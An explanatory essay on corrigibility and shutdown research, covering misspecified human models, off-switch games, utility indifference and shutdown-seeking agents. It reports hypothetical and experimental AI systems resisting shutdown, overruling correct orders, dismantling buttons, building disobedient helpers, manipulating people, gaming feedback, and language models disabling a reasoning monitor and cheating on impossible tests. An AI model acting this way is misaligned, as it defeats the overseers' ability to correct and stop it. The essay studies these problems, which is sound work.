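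These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. In each, the robot had to infer only one number, and each human model in the series moved directly closer to the truth because it mixed in more of the correct answer. A researcher who corrects one bias but misses another may not approach the truth so directly, and Milli and Dragan found that better predictions don't always lead to better inferences.

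*Human irrationality* (2021) separates the harm done by a bias from the harm done by not knowing about it. Its simulated people had various biases, and the robot either knew a person's bias or assumed the person was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the differences between biases did, and some biases even made inference easier for a robot that knew about them. In one case, a person who could look only four steps ahead walked to a small reward nearby because she couldn't see a larger one further off. The robot that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the small reward was nearly as good as the large one.

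Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who cannot avoid errors about which options a person has should, where possible, favour the kinds of error that do the least harm.

### Feedback on AI systems

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on people's ratings. Anca Dragan works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote both sets of experiments above. Her *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) gives examples of how ratings go wrong in practice. In one, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. In another, a user with an addiction rates answers that feed it higher than answers that would help her quit.

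Both users consistently rate the worse behaviour more highly, which is the harmful kind of error by Skalse and Abate's condition. Dragan also mentions a study in which researchers knew the true reward for a task and trained a model on human feedback. The evaluators thought the model had improved, but its performance had become worse.

Some errors appear only after training. A little persuasion may help a tutor, so people reward it. If they never see a large amount during training, the system may learn that more persuasion is always better.

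### What language models know about people

A language model may already contain many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann's robot lacks. Its training text includes many accounts of people who ate the cake and regretted it, along with other people's opinions about why. Dragan says that around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away an elaborate house of cards, because it had no way to infer that anyone cared about it. By 2024, she could ask Google's Gemini and get the answer that people would care about the house of cards.

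The impossibility result still applies because writing is also behaviour, and learning from it requires assuming that people mostly tell the truth about what they want and where they go wrong. That assumption is reasonable, and it saves the designer from describing hundreds of biases by hand. The remaining problem is the mistakes that most writers share, including biases that nobody has noticed yet.

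*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models do well on psychologists' decision tasks but don't learn as people do. A review, *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), places models' choices somewhere between human bias and economic rationality. The studies it covers found that models discount the future more steeply than people do and that nudges sway them more easily. A developer who used a model's own choices as a stand-in for a person's would therefore get the discount factor wrong, which is one of the errors that Skalse and Abate's models are not robust to. These findings don't count against the model's knowledge of human biases, since it is possible to describe a bias accurately without having it.

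Dragan mainly worries that a system may learn what people want and still do something else. Developers train the model to maximise a reward learned from feedback, including the feedback's errors, rather than to act on what it has learned about people's wishes. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which reviews research on reward hacking, describes a benchmark called ImpossibleBench that separates knowledge from action. It gives coding agents a written specification and a set of tests that contradict it, so an agent can pass every test only by violating the specification. The agent has the specification, so a lack of information can't explain the violation.

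In the shutdown experiments by Biyani and colleagues, agents tested on real developers' sessions rarely ignored a request to stop, but when they did, they had usually already confirmed that it was genuine. So when people state their wishes clearly, today's agents usually act on them, and many of the exceptions are not failures of understanding. The experiments cover only one simple wish, so they provide little evidence about cases like the cake, where the person's instructions and her interests may differ.

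Developers could try to close the gap by asking the model what people want and training on its answers. Dragan considers this promising but not yet reliable. She asked a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if improving their lives were too costly. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, it answered no, because the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when she asked only for a yes or no. Her example dates from 2024, but the later findings about nudges suggest that wording can still affect a model's answers.

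A system with the wrong goal can also be more dangerous if it knows what people want. If it mistakenly believes they want its bad plan, it has no reason to hide the plan, so they can notice and correct it. If it knows they would object, it can pursue the plan only by hiding it or keeping them from stopping it. Dragan therefore wants systems to ask for oversight before consequential decisions and to remain uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. Uncertainty helps when the feedback leaves a question open, such as whether a lot of persuasion is as welcome as a little, but she warns that it doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased.

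## Value learners with a wrong model of human reward

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to the human because her decision is evidence about what she wants. The more the robot has learned about her, the less it learns from her next decision, so it has less reason to defer. This is good for her if its model of her is right, because it will overrule her only when she is making a mistake. But a robot with a wrong model may become just as confident and overrule her when she is right.

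### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a supervision game with many rounds. In each round a person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both want the same thing, but only the person knows how much weight she gives each feature of an action, such as its speed or comfort. The robot estimates these weights from her orders, which are usually good but sometimes mistaken.

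The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that the robot gets, on average, compared with always obeying the human. If the robot has the right prior and the right model of the human's mistakes, this advantage is never negative in any round, because the robot picks the action with the highest expected reward given everything it has seen, and obeying is always an option. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake.

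Suppose a self-driving car can take its owner to work by the motorway or the coast road. One road is always better for her, worth 1 a day while the other is worth 0, but the car starts with no information about which. She orders the better road on 80% of mornings, so a car that always obeys averages 0.8 a day. A car that follows the majority of her orders so far, using her latest order to break ties, averages 0.896 on the third day and gets closer to 1 as the orders accumulate. If she ordered the better road on only 60% of mornings, this car's advantage over the obedient one would be smaller on the third day (0.048 instead of 0.096) but larger in the long run (0.4 instead of 0.2).

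Now suppose she never makes a mistake, but one day in five she has to drop her son at a school on the coast road. The car's model has no feature for the school. She still orders the motorway four times for every one time she orders the coast road, so her orders look the same as before. The car treats the school days as mistakes and overrules her, which earns 0.8 a day when obeying her would have earned 1. When the coast road orders really were mistakes, overruling her earned 0.2 a day more than obeying her.

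In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage. If a car considers only speed and can drive at ten different speeds, its model will always rank the fastest or the slowest as best, whatever weight it gives to speed, so it will refuse an order for any of the other eight. Each added feature gives the car more weightings under which an order could be the best choice. If the feature turns out not to matter, the car learns to give it a weight near zero.

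How a robot estimates the human's reward also affects whether it obeys her. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks the reward weights that make her orders most probable. It obeys her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best one, and its choices don't depend on how noisy it thinks she is. The robot that is optimal when its model is right has neither property. Suppose such a robot drives a car and starts out 90% sure that the motorway is better, and its owner orders the coast road twice. If it thinks she is right 80% of the time, its probability for the coast road rises to 64% and it obeys. If it thinks she is right 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 20% and it takes the motorway.

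### A robot with a sign error

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot whose reward formula may contain a bug. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, regardless of θ, a sign error changes the robot's formula for the risky action to 2 + 52θ. The robot does not know that such an error is possible.

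| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action for both values of θ, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. It learns nothing from an order to play safe, because it knows that the human occasionally makes mistakes and its formula implies that this order is one of them. Even learning that θ is 1 would only make the risky action look better.

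In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the remaining 95% of games can add at most 1.9, and the average is negative however she plays. If her orders are perfect and a working robot follows them, the average is exactly −1.05. A machine that always took the safe action would have given her 1.

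Carey then adds a shutdown button. The risky action now passes through an intermediate state where the human can order a shutdown, which is worth 0. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores the order, and the value stays at −1.05.

Suppose engineers hard-code the shutdown, so that her order takes effect whatever the robot calculates. She can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Allowing the risky action when θ is 0 raises the average to 1.45. Both figures assume that she sees where the robot is going in time to stop it. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later explicitly required the system to keep a human informed enough to request a shutdown when one would help.

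The hard-coded button stops working if the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing through the intermediate state. The faulty robot doesn't expect the human to press the button on purpose, because it believes she wants the risky action. But she might press it by accident, so the robot takes the detour and the value falls back to −1.05.

The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If the human's orders are perfect and the button doesn't work, the game has positive value when the chance of a sign error is below about 5.9%, and it is better than always playing safe when the chance is below about 2%. Carey's more general point doesn't depend on the numbers. The theorem that a robot can do better by disobeying assumes that its beliefs about θ are correct given the evidence, and a robot with the wrong formula draws the wrong conclusions from the human's orders. A wrong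 prior or discount rate can cause the same problem. A shutdown button that fails when the designers have made such a mistake is a poor design, because that is when people need it most.

### The problem of fully updated deference

A robot with no bugs in its code can also stop learning from human objections once it has learned everything its model allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raised it as an objection to Stuart Russell's approach at CHAI. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

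In Alexander's example, a robot thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with a probability of one third. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that the robot expects people to achieve 0.8 on their own after a shutdown. It can then compare three plans:

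- Guessing between red paperclips and yellow staples is worth 0.5.
- Accepting shutdown is worth 0.8.
- Staying on, finding out which product people want at a cost of 0.05, and then making it is worth 0.95.

If the first two plans were the only ones, the robot would let the programmer switch it off. The third plan gives it a reason to resist. Yudkowsky adds that a robot can foresee that it will eventually have all the evidence, so it will protect itself now.

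If the programmer does want yellow staples, the robot's resistance gets her 0.95 instead of 0.8, and her attempt to stop it was a mistake. But if she wants a garden, which isn't on the list, the robot will still settle on one of its three products and make it. It can interpret her protests only as evidence about which of the three she wants, and once it has settled that question, it learns nothing from further protests. Her safety then depends on which conclusion the robot reaches, and the designers fixed the possible conclusions when they wrote the list.

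Learning can also end before the robot is certain. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two readings of a person predict the same behaviour, as with the woman who eats cake, their relative probability never changes. A robot that starts 90% sure of one reading stays 90% sure. Despite its uncertainty, it has no reason to defer to her, because nothing she does can help it determine which reading is right.

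### Russell's defence of lasting uncertainty

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that machines will necessarily be uncertain about our objectives and that this uncertainty is crucial to making them safe. In the exchange that Alexander published, he says that the paperclip example works only because the designers gave zero probability to everything else people might want. A robot with a weak prior, one that spreads probability widely, would gradually converge on the truth, and until then it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

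Russell also questions whether a robot that stays on to observe is a threat. He sees no problem if observing is certain to be harmless. But if it might cause harm, because the robot is blocking a railway line or using up scarce resources, observing is an action the robot should propose before continuing.

This defence covers errors the robot can still correct, and it works as long as a human answer could change the robot's plans. Yudkowsky replies that a robot stops exploring when "it doesn't expect it can gather further evidence", which may happen long before it becomes certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently state would end up so far from human values that acting on its conclusions would destroy everything people care about.

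Russell has another answer for cases where the prior leaves out the true reward but includes something close to it. He argues that if the robot's final estimate gets people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, they will probably still be far better off than on their own. He is right, and the robot's refusal to shut down would then hardly matter. But he measures closeness by the outcome. Theorems about incomplete objectives show that an estimate can be right about almost every state, or about every attribute but one, and still lead to disaster when a capable agent optimises it.

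Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps to have a machine learn human values instead of having people write them down. Russell compares designing such a machine to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is far easier than finding the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but objects that a wrong rule doesn't help with shutdown.

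Alexander thinks their disagreement depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Yudkowsky's view that this is possible, since behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite. It doesn't support his stronger claim that every rule we can now state would end in ruin, which is a prediction he offers no proof of in the exchange.

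### Longer lists of possible rewards

A small prior probability on the correct reward formula can be enough to make a robot obey. Suppose the faulty robot in Carey's game gave the correct formula a probability of 1%, and the human gives the wrong order one time in 200. When she orders the safe action, the robot's probability that the risky one would leave her 50 worse off jumps from 0.5% to about 50%, so it obeys. The designers must have thought of sign errors for this to work, though they don't have to know which formula is right. Carey objects that a robot protected in this way against every mistake would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers would have to use approximations, which can also contain mistakes.

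Adding rewards to the list also doesn't correct a wrong human model. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* considers a robot that assumes people have a noisy impression of what they really want and act on it with random errors. Neither assumption is true, so the post argues that learning would end badly for almost any prior. As in the cake example, a robot that expects only random errors mistakes a bad habit for a preference, however many features it considers. People are in fact biased and understand their own wishes imperfectly, but that description is too vague for a robot to learn from.

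### Noticing a poor fit

A robot may be able to tell from a person's orders that its model of her reward is wrong, and so keep obeying her. Milli and colleagues give a maximum-likelihood robot a trial period in which it obeys every order. After each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about her reward. A robot with the right features nearly always would, so if this one often wouldn't, it keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

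The check would also catch the sign error in Carey's game if the robot could play some trial rounds first. When θ is 1, the human orders the safe action every time, which the faulty robot cannot explain. The robot passes the check when θ is 0, but its error is harmless in that case.

The test can miss smaller omissions. With only two roads, some set of weights makes either one the best, so a car whose model leaves out the school passes. With ten options and nine features, there is almost always a set of weights that makes any given option the best, so a robot that lacks one of ten features also passes. A longer list of features therefore makes a robot more obedient at first, but less likely to detect a missing feature.

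Carey describes an error that this check cannot catch. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the trial, the robot watches the person order "that action" and predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial, whenever it chooses that action, it performs the bad version. If the good version is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

Other researchers built continuous checks for robots that learn from a person's physical corrections to their movements. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot estimates how well its possible objectives explain each correction, and learns less from corrections they explain poorly. This significantly reduced unintended learning from corrections unrelated to the robot's features, and preserved performance when the corrections were relevant. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification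 in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot responds to a poor fit by learning a new feature, which repairs the model instead of only limiting the damage from its errors.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* acknowledges that these checks can miss a wrong list of objectives. If the list explains a person fairly well, the robot mistakes the misfit for slight noise, as the car does with the school days. Even when the fit is clearly poor, the robot cannot tell whether its list of objectives or its model of human behaviour is wrong. And if it falls back on obedience, it repeats the person's mistakes.

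Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides everything else the robot does. If it works, it protects people from errors in the reward formula, the prior and the way the robot classifies actions, because it relies on none of them. But the detour around the button shows that the robot must also have no reason to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small reason to keep it, even when its reward formula is wrong. Designers could try to arrange this by compensating the robot for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down.

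## Utility indifference and the shutdown button

Compensating an agent for shutting down is an old proposal in alignment research. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it turns against people. An ordinary agent would try to take control of the explosives or the person, but an agent that valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding would have no reason to try.

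Armstrong's method adjusts the agent's utility function around an event, such as a random measurement wired to the explosives. Among outcomes that share the same history up to the event, it adds a constant to the utility of those in which the explosives go off, so that on average they are worth as much as those in which the explosives don't. The designer needs access to the utility function but doesn't need to understand it. A robot with a wrong model of its owner's wishes would therefore accept shutdown as readily as a robot with the right one.

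### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this proposal into a precise problem. Their agent acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, which is their first attempt to state what they want and may contain mistakes. They also have a shutdown utility function, which rewards shutting down safely. They must combine the two so that the agent has reason to do the following:

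1. Shut down if someone presses the button.
2. Not prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. Not press it or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, maximise the normal utility function.

Soares and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers or block the shutdown button. They reject the approach of adding penalties for these behaviors, because an agent that gains from deception will look for a kind that the penalty doesn't cover.

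### The correction term

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 from shutting down, and there is an even chance that its owner will press the shutdown button. Leaving the button alone gives it an expected utility of 5. If disabling the button lowers its utility by 1, the robot will disable it, because that gives it 9.

The designer could add a fixed bonus of 10 for shutting down on command. The robot would then expect 10 with or without a press, so it would gain nothing by disabling the button. But this works only while continuing is worth 10. If the robot finds a way to earn 30, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 29. If its prospects fall to 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and getting someone to press it is worth 10. A robot that cannot reach its own button might then deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

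Soares and colleagues therefore test a correction that the agent recalculates for each first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

U_N is the agent's normal utility and U_S is its shutdown utility. If the button is pressed, the agent receives U_S plus a correction, f(a). The correction adds the U_N the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the U_S it expects from shutting down, so its expected total is the same whether or not the button is pressed. The correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still shuts down in whatever way U_S rates highest.

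| | Leave the button alone | Disable it at a cost of 1 | Dismantle it for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| With the correction | 10 | 9 | 11 |

The correction removes the robot's reason to avoid a press, so it won't pay to disable the button. But the correction gives it no reason to look after the button either, so if it can sell the parts for 1, it dismantles the button and gets 11 instead of 10.

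The result holds for any normal utility function, including a badly learned one. The robot with the sign error in Carey's game, for example, would no longer gain by avoiding its button. Until someone presses the button, though, the robot would still pursue the faulty objective as hard as before.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

Soares and colleagues prove that, until the corrected agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises the normal utility function and is certain that nobody will press the button. The corrected agent may know that a press is likely, but this knowledge doesn't affect its choices, because a press doesn't change the total utility it expects.

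Such an agent doesn't prepare for shutdown. Suppose the robot is building a helper, and making the helper respond to the button lowers the robot's utility by 0.1. If the robot leaves this out and its owner presses the button, the helper keeps running, which has a utility of −1,000 under the shutdown utility function. The correction then grows to 1,010, so the robot still expects 10 after a press. With an obedient helper, it would expect only 9.9. It therefore builds the disobedient helper, and would do so however small the gain in utility and however great the damage.

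The agent may also arrange for its button to be pressed when things go badly. In another example from the paper, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays up only after heads, so the expected normal utility given that it isn't pressed is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so building the arm is worth 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button could commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that its programmers would press the button for it.

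Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about causes might fix the problem with the arm. The problem with the helper is harder to fix because it exposes a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button won't use any resources to make its successors obedient. Telling it to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else would also be a mistake, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Neither utility function specifies how much an obedient successor is worth, so the designer has to decide.

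### What counts as shutting down

The construction takes the shutdown utility function as given, an assumption that Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. A program that has had little contact with the world can save itself to disk and turn off the power, but an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it suddenly let go of its heavy machinery. If it had to take down what it had built, parts of the agent might need to keep running for days.

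A newer paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, models shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task, so errors in the task's objective don't affect the value of stopping. But according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on regulating AI agents, this solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the stop. Someone still has to know what a stop would do to that infrastructure, such as its cranes.

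### A car factory that accepts correction

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) keeps the correction term but changes when the agent calculates it. In Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button, after which each new petrol car is worth −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, an agent with enough influence postpones the press for the whole simulation. With Holtman's correction, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps, then accepts the press and switches to electric cars, however much influence it has.

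Holtman's correction compares only what the agent could earn after the press under each reward function, so it doesn't compensate the agent for earlier losses. In his version of the coin example, the agent can gamble one step's production for double or nothing, and an arm presses the button if the agent loses. With a correction modelled on the 2015 one, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. Holtman's agent gambled only at even odds or better, though it was indifferent to the arm.

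Holtman traces part of the helper problem to the 2015 model, in which nothing can change the agent's utility function. He places the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could lose it. The agent foresees that a successor with different rewards would act differently, so it has a reason to preserve its reward function, including the part that applies after the button is pressed. A large enough bribe can outweigh that reason. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting its correction, and it refuses four but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the cat must offer about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too high a penalty could lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protection from meteorites and make it easier to blackmail.

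Even with its reward function intact, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. It will upgrade its petrol line just before someone presses the button and never use the upgrade. It also won't give up a single car to protect the machinery it will need to make electric cars. Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour, and a large penalty for failing to do so. With the penalty, the agent also prefers an assembly line it can stop to one it cannot. But the shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so the agent has no such reason to make sure it can stop a line that produces petrol engines. To close this gap, the designer would have to define "stopped" and "an agent that this agent created" with as few loopholes as possible. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer stoppable helpers anyway, because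 their own plans may change, but he doesn't prove it.

Subtracting the value of shutdown creates a stranger incentive. The agent can raise its correction by lowering the value that a hypothetical agent with only the shutdown reward would achieve, which it can do by building a device that would detect such an agent and sabotage its electric cars. The device never goes off, because the real agent has a different reward function, but it makes the subtracted number smaller. The online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* describes an earlier correction with a similar flaw and concludes "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Holtman's improved design calculates both values as if the agent's physical reward function stayed the same, so the device would have nothing to detect.

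Holtman's agent also behaves like the robot that sells its button. If pressing or disabling the button would raise production by 1%, the agent does it. Holtman proposes making both difficult. For example, people could regularly send the agent signed messages permitting it to continue. If the messages stopped, the agent would treat that as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

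He also suggests a way to avoid specifying safe shutdown in advance. Once someone presses the button, the agent could accept an authorised update to its normal reward function. People could then write the shutdown instructions knowing what the agent has been doing. This makes the designer's task much easier, but the designer must still specify who can authorise an update, and the people writing it need enough time to get it right.

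### Preparing for a press without influencing it

Under causal indifference, the agent prepares for shutdown but ignores its own influence on whether shutdown happens. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes this with a hidden mechanism that jams the button with a tiny probability, pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. The agent cares only about the cases in which the mechanism acts. It pursues its normal utility if the button is jammed and its shutdown utility if the mechanism pushes the button down. In these cases, pushing on the button has no effect.

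If the two cases have equal weight, the robot with the helper now makes the right choice. An obedient helper is worth the average of 9.9 and 0, or 4.95, while a disobedient one is worth the average of 10 and −1,000, or −495. The arm in the coin example gains nothing because it can't move a jammed button.

Ignoring almost everything that is likely to happen causes problems, however. The agent acts as if whether the button is pressed had nothing to do with whether anyone was pushing it, so it will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. A more dangerous problem arises if people would bomb the machine when the button failed. Because the agent cares about cases in which someone pushes a jammed button and then resorts to bombing, it has a reason to prevent the bombing, perhaps by manipulating people. People could remove this incentive by promising not to use bombs, but Taylor considers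 that solution brittle and unrealistic.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what must be true of both the agent and the human for shutdown to protect her. Their example is a chatbot that developers have trained to keep people talking. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and if she does, it can open a new chat window. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

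- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever her information implies that she would be better off if it stopped.
- **Caution:** on average, shutting the agent down leaves the human with a utility of at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that even an alert human doesn't dare to stop it. Together, the conditions guarantee the human an average utility of at least 0. Whenever stopping would be better for her, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down would give her an average utility of at least 0.

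Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance, because an agent that gains nothing by influencing a shutdown request may have another reason to mislead the human. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulating the human directly raises the agent's ordinary reward, so agents with either kind of indifference manipulate her. She may then fail to request a shutdown she would prefer. The agents obey every request they receive, but her average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if they had shut down.

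Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference works under two further assumptions, that some obedient policy exists and that the agent's best policies already ensure vigilance and caution. Utility indifference also requires that the agent can still obey after doing whatever its normal objective recommends, an assumption that the disobedient helper violates.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints while the agent maximises some other reward. It works whenever a policy that meets all three exists, but the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had this function could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) makes a similar objection and uses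 separate safety objectives instead.

This objection is serious, but meeting the constraints takes less information than specifying a complete utility function. To be vigilant, the human only has to know whether stopping is better than continuing, and someone watching a robot head for a glass door can usually tell. The comparison is harder for a long plan whose effects she can't foresee. Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate such plans and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They don't expect every such method to meet their strict standard, which requires vigilance with probability 1.

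### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or other update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort disabling the button. Hudson then gives each action the long-term reward that the agent would expect if it refused updates, whether or not it does refuse, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. The agent receives this entire reward when it chooses an action and gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

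In the button example, leaving the button alone is worth 10 if the robot refuses shutdown and 10 + δ if it accepts. Disabling the button is worth 9 or 9 + δ. So the robot leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. The robot gains nothing by building the arm, because the reward is calculated as if the robot would refuse the press. But if the robot can sell the button for 1, dismantling it is worth 11 + δ. Hudson warns designers to make sure that disrupting the update channel always leaves the robot worse off.

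The designer must specify which channels carry legitimate updates. The original goal must place no value on its own survival. To make the agent build only obedient successors, Hudson adds a large penalty for actions that create any other kind, which requires a known list of those actions. Hudson leaves a general definition of them to future work and suggests that, for now, the list could cover training a neural network on a goal that resists correction. In complex settings, a learned predictor must also estimate the rewards, and its errors could change which action looks best.

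Hudson tested the idea on three language models with coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, which they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. They still cheated about as often, 92% of the time compared with 87%. This is the intended result, since the transformation makes a bad goal correctable without improving it. But the models got the new goal from a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that training would instil it. If training instilled only the original goal, the agent would have a reason to refuse shutdown and a way to do so without giving anything up.

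### Agents that seek shutdown

Some researchers question the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) goes further and defends building agents whose goal is shutdown. If such an agent gained the ability to escape human control, it would use that ability to shut itself down, which would also warn its developers that it had become dangerously capable.

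This goal may be easier to specify than most human values, but it revives the worry that an agent will misbehave to get people to press the button. The risk is greatest for an agent that is too weak to reach the button but strong enough to frighten people into pressing it. Goldstein considers the problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

*The Law of Stop* describes a version by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in which useful work is a secondary goal. A weak system can't shut itself down, so it does the work people assign it. A system strong enough to defeat its containment shuts itself down instead. The protection lasts only if developers then stop building stronger systems, which the agent's utility function can't make them do.

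## Agents with incomplete preferences about shutdown

A correction term and a goal of shutdown both set how much an agent values shutdown compared with carrying on. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building an agent that never makes this comparison. The proposal grew out of a theorem in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that, under six conditions that sound harmless, an agent with any preference about whether people press its shutdown button will try to influence whether they press it.

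### Six conditions

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions affect only the probability of a press. Suppose a robot's owner has a 50% chance of pressing the button if the robot leaves it alone, 10% if the robot tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Each action is then a lottery between carrying on and shutting down.

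| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Carries the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Induction | It predicts what each action would lead to at the next step, and judges the action by that | Yes |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button | Yes |
| Better Chances | It prefers one lottery to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second | Yes |
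| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries stays the same whatever else is available | No |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two results it ranks equally makes no difference to it | No |

Backward Induction makes the robot treat preventing a press as a 90% chance of carrying on. Under the second condition, the robot doesn't count the interference itself as a drawback. By Better Chances, a robot that prefers carrying on then chooses prevention, because the other actions give it only a 50% or 10% chance. By the same reasoning, a robot that prefers shutdown tries to cause a press. The remaining conditions keep the robot's comparisons consistent across actions.

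The proof makes no assumption about human values. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, it also doesn't count possible goals, so it can't show how many agents have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed.

### Why useful agents usually have a preference

Thornley's second theorem addresses this gap by also assuming completeness. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or ranks them equal, so that even the slightest improvement to either would break the tie.

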